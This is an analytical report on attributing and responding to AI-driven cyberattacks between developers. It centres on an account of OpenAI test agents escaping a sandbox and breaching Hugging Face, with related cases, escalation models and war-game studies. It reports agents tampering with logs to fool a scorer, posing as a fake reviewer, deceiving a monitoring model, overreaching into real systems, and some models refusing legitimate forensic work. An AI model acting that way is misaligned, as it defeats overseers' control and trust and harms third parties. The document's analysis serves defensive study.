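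In a conflict between AI developers, the attacker's goal after getting in also matters. Taking a rival's service offline might need only a few hours of access, and the evidence suggests that automated attackers are already well suited to that. Secretly spoiling a training run could require weeks of undetected interference while engineers investigate every strange result. AISI's test did not measure whether a model can stay hidden, so there is much less reason to think that speed helps here. If an attacker has to remain for a month, defenders have that month to notice it, even if it got in within 15 hours.

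## Finding out who attacked and whether it was meant

A defender can detect an intruder, and even remove it, without learning who sent it. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intruders were OpenAI models during a test, and OpenAI did not know about the break-in.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computers. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never meant to release. The models worked as agents, without some of their usual safeguards, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. They escaped and searched for the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might be storing. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in late August, dates the compromise of Hugging Face's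 production systems to between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that the company's services use. The company thought the agents ran on software built for security research, which was close to the truth. It did not know which model powered them, and wrongly suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or an openly available model without any. On 20 July its chief executive, Clem Delangue, still assumed that people were behind the attack, and said the company had probably caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

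OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research systems, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and they told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its own investigators had found that an attacker took them. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the attackers.

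The two companies solved the case by comparing records. It is not public when Hugging Face first saw the server name. The name alone would not have proved much, because OpenAI could have been another victim or someone could have planted the name.

### What AI could tell the victim

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this helped it spot the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

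The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried for the analysis refused much of the work, because it involved showing them real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

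Hugging Face was less able to separate real damage from decoys than the disclosure suggests. The agents had scattered code from their test across the systems, and it looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell this code from real rootkits. The SANS article is by a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident. Much of the repair cost therefore came from misleading evidence that nobody had planted on purpose.

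That post-mortem, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), lists signs that an attacker is an AI agent, including many actions in parallel, needless repetition, invented material in the logs and routes that a person would be unlikely to take. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* adds that very skilled steps often came just before pointless or malformed commands. These signs are good evidence that an AI agent carried out the attack, but they don't show which of the many organisations that run AI agents was responsible.

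An AI investigator may also believe what an AI attacker wrote. In September, Anthropic reported a test in which a monitoring model reviewed the record of a different intrusion, by its model Claude Mythos 5. The monitoring model read the intruder's reasoning, accepted its claim that the surroundings were simulated, and missed the attack. Investigators should probably base at least one analysis on the attacker's actions alone, with its explanations removed.

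### Four levels of attribution

Identifying an attacker involves several questions, and a defender can be sure of the answer to one while knowing almost nothing about the next. Times in the table are counted from 13 July, when the intrusion at Hugging Face ended.

| Level | What the defender wants to know | Main evidence | Time taken in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Which computers and programs carried out the attack | Logs, network addresses, stolen credentials, the attacker's habits | 3 days to report an AI agent, 8 to name a model publicly |
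| Operator | Who was running them | Records held by hosting companies, account owners and the suspect | 7 days |
| Sponsor | Who ordered or paid for the attack | Internal messages, payments, intelligence, testimony | No separate sponsor |
| Intent | Whether anyone meant it, and what they wanted | Instructions to the agents, what the agents took or damaged | 8 days for OpenAI's account, about 6 weeks for an outside check |

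Doubts accumulate from one level to the next. Suppose Marlow is 95% sure that an attack came from Teller's computers. If it did, Marlow is 85% sure that Teller, not an intruder, was running them. If so, Marlow is 70% sure that Teller meant harm. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 57%. That is far below the 91% that retaliation required in the earlier example of a damaged training run, even though Marlow could truthfully tell its board it was 95% sure where the attack came from.

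More time doesn't always help. The sabotage program fast16 is two decades old, and nobody has publicly proved who made it.

Hugging Face's logs contained some evidence about intent. The agents went after solutions to a security test, which a commercial competitor would hardly want. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. But a suspicious reader could have argued from the same logs that this was espionage, because the agents also downloaded four private code repositories, which a commercial spy might well have targeted first.

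The agents' instructions would settle much of this, but the operator holds them and has an interest in calling the attack an accident. OpenAI let three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had tried to tamper with logs to deceive the test's scorer. So even an honest operator's records need checking, because its agents may have altered them.

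When an AI agent carries out an attack, investigators also have to ask what the agent was trying to do, apart from what its operator wanted. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real companies because they believed the targets were part of an exercise, but it withdrew that explanation in September after more careful work. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. An agent's stated reason for an attack is therefore weak evidence of why it attacked, even when its developer repeats that reason in good faith.

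### Attacks that no rival had decided on

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers searched their records or answered reporters' questions, which revealed cases besides the one at Hugging Face.

| Whose models, and what they entered | When | How it came to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, outside systems | January | Anthropic's further search of its records in August | September |
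| Anthropic's, three organisations | From April | Anthropic's search of its records in July | 30 July |
| Google's, three companies | May | Google knew by July | September, after a newspaper asked |
| OpenAI's, RubyGems, a public library of software | May | A report by outside researchers | September |
| OpenAI's, Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face's own detection | 16 July, with OpenAI named on 21 July |

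The dates for Google and RubyGems come from Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), a running collection of such cases. In a similar case, Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error.

Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs to find those cases. Its later search covered about 481 million records, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. A developer can evidently attack someone without knowing it and then need weeks of searching to find out.

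The Meta and Google cases and the three that Anthropic disclosed in July all involved test environments run by one outside firm, Irregular. A victim might have traced the traffic to Irregular's machines and concluded that a small security company was attacking it, perhaps for a client. The victim would have identified the right machine and roughly the right operator, but would have been wrong about the intent.

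Even the choice of victim can be accidental. During one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. A security company's scanner ran the package automatically, and the model used the credentials it obtained to get further into that company's systems. Anthropic says the model did not know the company existed when it published the package. To the company, the intrusion would have looked like a deliberate attack on a firm with valuable secrets.

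These cases show that an attack by a rival's AI may not be the rival's decision, but they are weak evidence of how often that is true. Developers have reason to disclose accidents, if only because the press may report them anyway, while anyone who attacks a competitor on purpose will keep quiet. As with faults in a training run, judging the cause depends partly on how likely a deliberate attack was to begin with, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. The known cases also arose in unusual conditions. In most of them, the developer had removed safeguards and told a model to break into something. A rival's ordinary customer-service agent is much less likely to gain access to another company's database.

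Now that several large companies have attacked strangers by mistake, a company that attacks deliberately could believably claim that a test had reached outside systems by accident. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's models apparently took no information from the systems they entered, and details like that make such an excuse easier to accept. A company that claims an accident but won't show its instructions and logs to an outside investigator deserves less benefit of the doubt.

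### False flags and the wrong target

An attacker can also make someone else appear responsible, which is called a false flag. An attacker flooding a service with traffic doesn't need replies, so it can put a false return address on its messages. This doesn't work for an intruder who needs replies in order to steal or change something, so intruders usually go through someone else's computer. In both cases, a victim that retaliates against the apparent source hits the wrong target.

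In a 2014 interview with James Bamford for *Wired*, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, said that the agency was developing a programme called MonsterMind. It would watch internet traffic for the start of a foreign attack, block the attack and possibly strike back, all without a person involved. Snowden objected that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. The same objection applies to any system that strikes back automatically. Snowden's description is the main public evidence that MonsterMind existed, so it's unclear how much of it the agency built.

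The visible source of the Hugging Face attack was misleading, even though no one had planted a false flag. The agents worked through other people's accounts at four outside services, using one as a relay and another for storage. They also took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet, and launched much of the attack from there. Modal's own platform was intact. On 30 July, more than two weeks after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face was still correcting its account of who had set up that program. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it was an unknown third party, and ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved.

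Hugging Face did not strike back. An automatic counterattack on the visible source could have disabled services used by Modal's customers or by the owners of the borrowed accounts. It would not have affected the models, which were running at OpenAI. If it had somehow reached OpenAI, it would have hit a company that had not intended an attack and that helped investigate as soon as it understood what had happened. Some strategists argue that deterrence can work without attribution, but a defender still has to choose a target for a counterattack.

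Knowing which model an attacker used doesn't reveal who the attacker is. The Chinese state-sponsored group in the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude, an American model, while Hugging Face's defenders used a Chinese one. Any customer can leave traces of a commercial model, and anyone can if the model is open.

AI agents have also disguised themselves without anyone asking them to. In late July the UK AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test attempts, according to Willison. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone warned that the code was malware, the agent used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing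 wrong. The attempt failed, but an investigator who believed the reviewer was real would have been looking for two people instead of one AI agent.

### Waiting, replying or asking

The harm from waiting to identify an attacker depends mainly on whether the attacker still has access. Hugging Face had removed the intruder and replaced the affected credentials by 16 July, so waiting four more days did it little further harm. In that time, its main suspect changed from an unknown criminal to a business partner. A company whose service is still going down every hour can't wait that long, and attribution sometimes takes much longer. The RubyGems attack was attributed to OpenAI four months after it happened.

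A defender who is unsure who attacked, or whether the attack was intentional, can still respond reasonably if the response requires no more attribution than the defender has. A defender who knows only which machine the attack came from can block its address or ask the hosting company to shut it down. These steps are reasonable whether the machine's owner is an attacker or another victim. To demand compensation, the defender must know who the operator is, but perhaps not whether the operator intended harm, since a careless company may also have to pay. Punishment depends on intent, which is usually established last, so a defender whose first response is to punish is relying on the weakest part of the evidence.

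Asking the suspect takes little effort and is probably underused, at least between companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on the same day that they compared credentials. But a suspect can be wrong without knowing it. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on the day of the 17 July call whether OpenAI's models were responsible, OpenAI would probably have sincerely said no.

A denial should change a defender's mind only slightly. Suppose Marlow thinks there is a 60% chance that Teller's software attacked it. If it did, there is an 80% chance that Teller will deny it, either because it is lying or because it doesn't know. If it didn't, Teller will certainly deny it. After a denial, the probability that Teller's software was responsible falls to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.40), or about 55%. An admission would establish who did it, but not whether Teller meant it.

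Marlow would learn more by asking Teller a question whose answer it can check, such as whether specific credentials appear in Teller's systems. Teller's engineers can search for those, whereas asking "Did you attack us?" invites a denial. Marlow should withhold some details, because a suspect that has seen the whole list can no longer confirm it independently. The match between OpenAI's files and Hugging Face's list was convincing because each company had found the same credentials on its own.

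Asking a guilty rival tells it what the defender has found and gives it time to destroy evidence. Teller's lawyers may also forbid any answer, especially if an admission could lead to a lawsuit. A state that ordered the attack has even less reason to be truthful. In such cases the defender may do better to start with the owner of the machine the attack passed through. Modal had its own records and little reason to protect the attacker, and it could explain that the agent had come in through one customer's unsecured program.

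## Estimating whether replies will feed on each other

Suppose Marlow has checked its evidence and concluded that Teller attacked it on purpose. Replying could still make things worse, because Teller may respond, and Marlow may then respond again. The exchange will fade or grow depending on how strongly each side responds to the other.

### A model with two numbers

Let a be the strength of Marlow's answer divided by the strength of the attack that prompted it, and let b be the same ratio for Teller. If Teller attacks with strength 1, Marlow answers with strength a, and Teller comes back with strength a × b. This product is the loop gain, g = ab. After n full rounds, Teller's attack has strength g^n.

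| Loop gain | Strength after 10 rounds | Strength after 50 rounds | All of Teller's attacks added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.00001 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 58 | 640 million | no limit |

When *g* is below 1, Teller's attacks add up to 1/(1 − *g*) times the first one. If *g* is 0.8, Marlow suffers five times the original damage before the exchange dies out, and Teller suffers *a* times that amount. The total rises steeply as *g* approaches 1, so an estimate of "about 0.9, give or take 0.1" covers everything from a fivefold total to an exchange that never ends.

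At a gain of 1.1, the attack is 117 times as strong after 50 rounds. Those rounds take 50 seconds if two programs answer each other once a second, and 50 days if two committees meet every morning. Speed determines how long people have to step in, but whether they need to depends on the gain. For example, an exchange with a gain of 0.8 and one-second rounds will be practically over before anyone has read the alert.

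Whether the exchange grows depends only on the gain, which is the product of the two sides' response ratios, so either side can stop the growth alone. If Teller always answers with 1.25 times what it receives, the exchange dies out as long as Marlow answers with less than 0.8 times what it receives. But two sides that both intend to be fair can easily end up with a gain above 1. If each overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20% and answers in proportion, the gain is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

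Uncertain attribution can have the same effect. Suppose each victim answers with 0.6 times what it received. Between two companies, the gain is 0.36 and the exchange soon ends. Now suppose there are three companies, and each victim hits both of the others at 0.6 times what it received because it can't tell which one attacked it. Each round of retaliation then does 1.2 times as much total damage as the one before, so the conflict grows even though each individual reply is weaker than the attack that provoked it.

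The model is crude. It treats a and b as constants, but no attack grows 640 million times stronger, because attackers run out of access, machines or willingness to continue. It also covers only attacks that are replies, while a state that wants to delay a rival's model will attack whether or not the rival retaliates. If such attacks arrive with strength s every round, the damage per round settles at s/(1 − g). If the victim never retaliates, the damage per round is still s.

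### Two pricing programs

In April 2011 two booksellers' programs got into a loop of this kind on Amazon. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) reprints the account of Michael Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million each.

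Eisen worked out both sellers' rules by reloading the page over several days. Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, presumably to undercut it slightly. Some hours later, the second seller raised its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and wanted enough margin to buy the other copy if someone ordered it.

The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the second seller's program then cut its price to $134.97. A climb from around those prices to the peak would have taken about seven weeks.

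Neither rule looks dangerous by itself, and the first seller's rule always set its price below its rival's. But to stop the climb, that seller would have had to undercut by more than 21%, and it undercut by only 0.17%. With one round of price changes a day, both sellers had plenty of time to step in, but neither was watching.

### Measuring the gain from inside an exchange

Eisen could measure the gain because Amazon displays its sellers' prices. Marlow would have to rely on its own logs. Suppose Teller floods Marlow's service four times, causing outages of 20, 26, 33 and 44 minutes, and Marlow replies after each one. Each outage is about 1.3 times as long as the one before, so the gain is about 1.3. Marlow can also measure its own replies. If they have been 1.1 times as large as the attacks they answered, Teller's attacks must be about 1.18 times as large as the replies that preceded them.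 Marlow could then bring the gain down to 0.8 by cutting its replies to 0.68 times the size of the attacks.

Four outages are a small sample, and they may be getting longer for a reason unrelated to Marlow's replies, such as Teller adding machines on a schedule it fixed months ago. Marlow can test this by leaving an attack unanswered. If the next outage is much shorter, the replies were probably making the outages longer. If it still lasts 57 minutes, they probably weren't, and Marlow will need another way to end the attacks. Marlow may have to repeat the test, because one skipped reply could coincide with a change at Teller's end.

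Minutes of outage are a convenient measure because both sides can count them. If Teller switches from flooding to planting false data, Marlow has no agreed way to convert the false data into minutes of outage, so the gain it calculates will depend heavily on how harmful it judges false data to be.

### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Tit-for-tat answers every act with one of the same size, so its loop gain is exactly 1. A mistake then neither grows nor fades.

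Researchers usually study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, cooperating means leaving the rival alone and defecting means attacking it. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

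Suppose Marlow and Teller both play tit-for-tat and occasionally misread each other. They can be in one of four states.

| This round | Next round if nobody errs | Next round if one side errs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | Neither attacks | One side attacks |
| Only Marlow attacks | Only Teller attacks | Neither attacks, or both do |
| Only Teller attacks | Only Marlow attacks | Neither attacks, or both do |
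| Both attack | Both attack | One side attacks |

The first misreading ends the peace and starts a feud in which the two sides take turns attacking. The feud lasts until the next error, which is equally likely to restore peace or to set both sides attacking at once. Only another error can end the mutual attacks. Any error ends a period of peace, but only half of the errors made during a feud restore it, so the pair spends twice as much time feuding as at peace. For the same reason, it spends twice as much time feuding as in mutual attack. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time at peace, half in a feud and a quarter in mutual attack. Each side therefore cooperates only half the time, as often as if it decided by coin toss.

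Whether replies feed on each other doesn't depend on how often each side misreads the other's moves. Better detection only delays the breakdown. If each side misreads one move in a hundred, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, which is less than a minute for programs that act once a second.

One remedy is generosity, or letting some attacks go unanswered. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 version, the player forgives an attack about 30% of the time, according to Frozen Evolution's *Generous Tit for Tat*. This lowers the average reply to 0.7 of the attack and the loop gain to 0.49. An accidental attack then leads to about 3.3 attacks in total, counting the first one and both sides' replies. With the same 1% error rate, two generous players cooperate about 97% of the time. However, a rival's deliberate attacks also go unanswered about 30% of the time.

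Contrition avoids this drawback. A contrite player who has attacked by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it, and both sides then resume cooperating. A player who did nothing wrong still retaliates whenever attacked. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generosity works well against players who have not adapted to errors, and that contrition works even better against players who have.

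However, Wu and Axelrod define noise as an error in carrying out a choice, and a contrite player has to know that it erred. Marlow's mistake was different because it believed its false product pages were a justified reply, so it saw nothing to be contrite about. When Teller retaliated, Marlow would have seen a second unprovoked attack. Two contrite players in this position feud just as ordinary tit-for-tat players do. Generosity still works because it doesn't require either side to know who was at fault.

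### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and soon recovered most of the loss. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated what became known as the flash crash. MarketWatch printed an edited summary of their report in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

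The crash began in the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Bad news about European government debt had unsettled the markets all day, and by 2:30 p.m. standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The company had made a sale at least that large within the past year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

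High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much, bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. Because volume had gone up, the selling program sold faster. But much of that volume came from firms trading the same contracts back and forth, so it was not the sign of plentiful buyers that heavy trading normally is. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more.

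The loop gain in that part of the crash would have depended on how much trading each sale set off. With a 9% rule, the program's sales feed on themselves without limit only if each contract it sells leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading. Fast resale raises that number, although none of the firms involved would have known they were part of the loop.

Meanwhile, offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the E-Mini's price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. An automatic five-second trading pause halted the fall at 2:45:28, and the price then began to recover.

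Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many firms' trading systems had shut themselves off when prices moved too far, and the firms had to decide whether to switch them back on. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the report, the firms told investigators that they couldn't tell whether prices were really falling that fast or their data was wrong, and many decided to stop trading. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, and nobody spent the about $25 million that would have stopped the fall. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them.

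Each firm that withdrew was being careful, but together the withdrawals made the crash worse. This loop differs from retaliation because no firm was responding to an attack by another. A similar loop is plausible in a conflict over AI. If Marlow's and Teller's attacks alarmed the cloud companies and data suppliers that many developers share, and those companies' automated defences all cut off unfamiliar traffic within the same hour, the cut-offs could do more damage than the attacks.

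### Who or what caused it

The official account starts with the large sale, but critics pointed out that the sale's timing doesn't match the fall very well. Half of the 75,000 contracts were sold after 2:45, while the price was recovering. The exchange that runs the E-Mini market called the sale legitimate hedging and noted that it made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. Berman answers that the sale mattered because it changed how other traders behaved, and that this effect took several minutes to spread.

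In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the role of high-frequency traders using records that identify the account behind each trade. They concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last contracts available at a price just before the price moved. In the later journal version, they report that on the three days before the crash, the 16 most active accounts made about 34% of the trades that accepted a standing offer to buy, but 55% of those trades for the last 100 contracts before the price dropped.

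The journal version also found that these accounts' trading pattern did not change when prices collapsed. They held no more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their behaviour was harmless on Monday but made the crash worse on Thursday, when there were too few other buyers. This is probably the most useful finding about the flash crash for estimating loop gain, which depends on conditions as well as on each side's rules. Two programs that passed a test together on a quiet day could therefore still escalate out of control under stress.

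The agreement between Kirilenko and colleagues and the regulators is weaker evidence than it seems, because the official report drew on an early version of the Kirilenko paper. Other researchers emphasize different factors. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs in the hours before the crash that trading had become unusually risky for firms that stand ready to buy and sell. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-Mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) describes a theory by Cespa and Foucault that closely resembles the loop-gain model. In their theory, prices become less informative when fewer firms are willing to trade, which makes firms even less willing to trade.

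Even basic facts about the sale are disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed an order that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that type. Five years after the crash, US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it with large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and that still seems right. A feedback loop needs a trigger, but when traders were that nervous, a different trigger might have had much the same effect.

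### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, applies the idea of a flash crash to armed conflict in *Army of None* (2018). In what he calls a "flash war", rival states' autonomous weapons react to one another in ways nobody planned, and the fighting escalates before commanders can stop it. Like traders, militaries compete to be faster. They also keep their programs secret, so neither side can find out beforehand how its own will interact with the other's. No one can halt a war between two countries the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everybody.

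*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an extreme, invented case. States build "red lines" into fleets of military drones, and leaders tighten them during negotiations to look tough. The automated defences cover little at first but respond too strongly. Each counterattack crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and leaders who try to reverse the process appear weak to their own citizens. The escalation ends in a global war that kills almost everyone. The paper presents this as a possibility to avoid and doesn't estimate its likelihood. The most believable part is the tightening of red lines, which raises the loop gain in peacetime, when nothing happens that would reveal the change.

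A flash war over AI systems would need the attacks to behave somewhat like trades. E-Mini traders all used one exchange, saw the same price and could react within a fraction of a second. Some attacks on AI come close to this. Marlow's engineers would notice a flood of requests immediately, and a program could respond just as fast. The three Claude agents that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment also shared a server, where each could quickly see what the others had done.

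Many other attacks are slow and hidden, and a company can't respond to data poisoning it hasn't noticed. In the earlier example, two companies that overestimated damage by 20% had a gain of 1.44. If each notices only 60% of the attacks against it, the average gain falls to about 0.52. Secrecy therefore reduces retaliation, though the victim still suffers the damage. But a company that discovers a year of sabotage all at once may retaliate for all of it together.

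A slow exchange can do far more harm than a fast one that draws more attention. If two developers poison each other's data once per training run, a round might take three months, and at a gain of 1.5 the attacks would be about 26 times as strong after two years. If two programs flood each other every minute at a gain of 0.9, the attacks would fall to about 0.2% of their starting strength within an hour.

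Unlike traders, attackers also use up their means. A firm can sell a contract, buy it back and sell it again, but a break-in often reveals the weakness it relied on, and the victim then repairs it. Just Security cites an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, according to which Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as the hackers exhausted the resources they had prepared. An exchange that starts with a gain above 1 may therefore fall below it once both sides have used their best attacks. AI weakens this limit, because skilled people were the scarce resource in Ukraine and AI models can now do much of their work cheaply. The limit never applied to floods of traffic and false web pages, which an attacker can repeat as long as the machines keep running.

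The comparison with markets makes the damage look easier to reverse than it is. Share prices recovered within about 20 minutes because low prices attract buyers, and the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades. Nobody can cancel a theft of data, and a ruined training run has no equivalent of buyers drawn in by low prices.

### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

States have been hacking one another for decades, and the exchanges have rarely led to anything much worse. If computer attacks naturally had a loop gain above 1, some of those rivalries should have escalated out of control by now.

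*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) gives several reasons why cyberattacks may not lead to escalation. A state needs access to a suitable target to retaliate, and getting that access can take months, so it may have no reply ready when it wants one. The effects of a reply are hard to predict and often limited. The state may also lose a secret capability by using it. And because most cyberattacks do modest damage, governments seldom see a reason to respond with bombs.

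Public attitudes may also limit escalation. In survey experiments by Kreps and Schneider (2019), Americans were considerably less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack, even when they thought the two had done comparable damage.

Just Security's explanation is that human operators kept each operation within limits and could call it off. If it is right, we can infer from the record that the gain stays below 1 while people are in the loop, but little about what would happen without them. Automation would also weaken some of the other reasons. A state whose agents can break into a new network overnight will more often have a reply ready, and the public's reluctance to retaliate can't restrain a program that doesn't wait for a decision. The limited effects of most cyberattacks are more likely to last, although losing a frontier training run would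 do more harm than most hacks have.

The reasons were nearly always present together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. People were in charge of nearly every operation on record, so there is no similar set of automated exchanges for comparison. The record also leaves out whatever both sides kept secret, such as any covert replies to covert attacks. The little public evidence from machines is mixed, since Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents produced both sabotage and truces.

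Even if the pattern of restraint continues after automation, agents could do more damage by attacking more often. At a steady gain of 0.5, the whole exchange does twice the damage of its opening attack by the time it dies out. If agents make opening attacks ten times as common and the gain stays the same, the total damage is ten times as large, and there are ten times as many chances for someone to misread an attack.

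## Deciding what machines may do without a person

By Sunday in the hypothetical scenario, Marlow's defence program had moved from serving false product pages to looking for a way into Teller's servers, and nobody had approved either step. To avoid this, a company or government has to decide beforehand whether a machine may choose how to respond at all, and which responses it may carry out before a person reviews them.

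If a language model makes the decisions, it matters what language models tend to choose in a conflict. Most of the evidence on this comes from war games.

### What language models choose in war games

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of eight invented countries and let the countries interact. Most models escalated, and some got into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear attacks. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

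*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them directly for a team's decision or had them write out the players' discussion first.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention, then chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The action did not have to match the intention. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced one side's choice with a harsher action, and only that side knew it was an accident.

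At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war happened three times, twice because of an accident. The ladder included eight ways to concede, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

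GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. These are small numbers, and Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the scenario as well as the deadline may have changed the model's behaviour.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, reports more reassuring results. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model had to pick one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though the rate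 of nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22%.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it arises because a game offers many chances to cross a line. A 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 27% over a game of average length. The rest presumably comes from the opponent, the scenario and the instruction to play a leader who wants to win.

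### How much the wording decides

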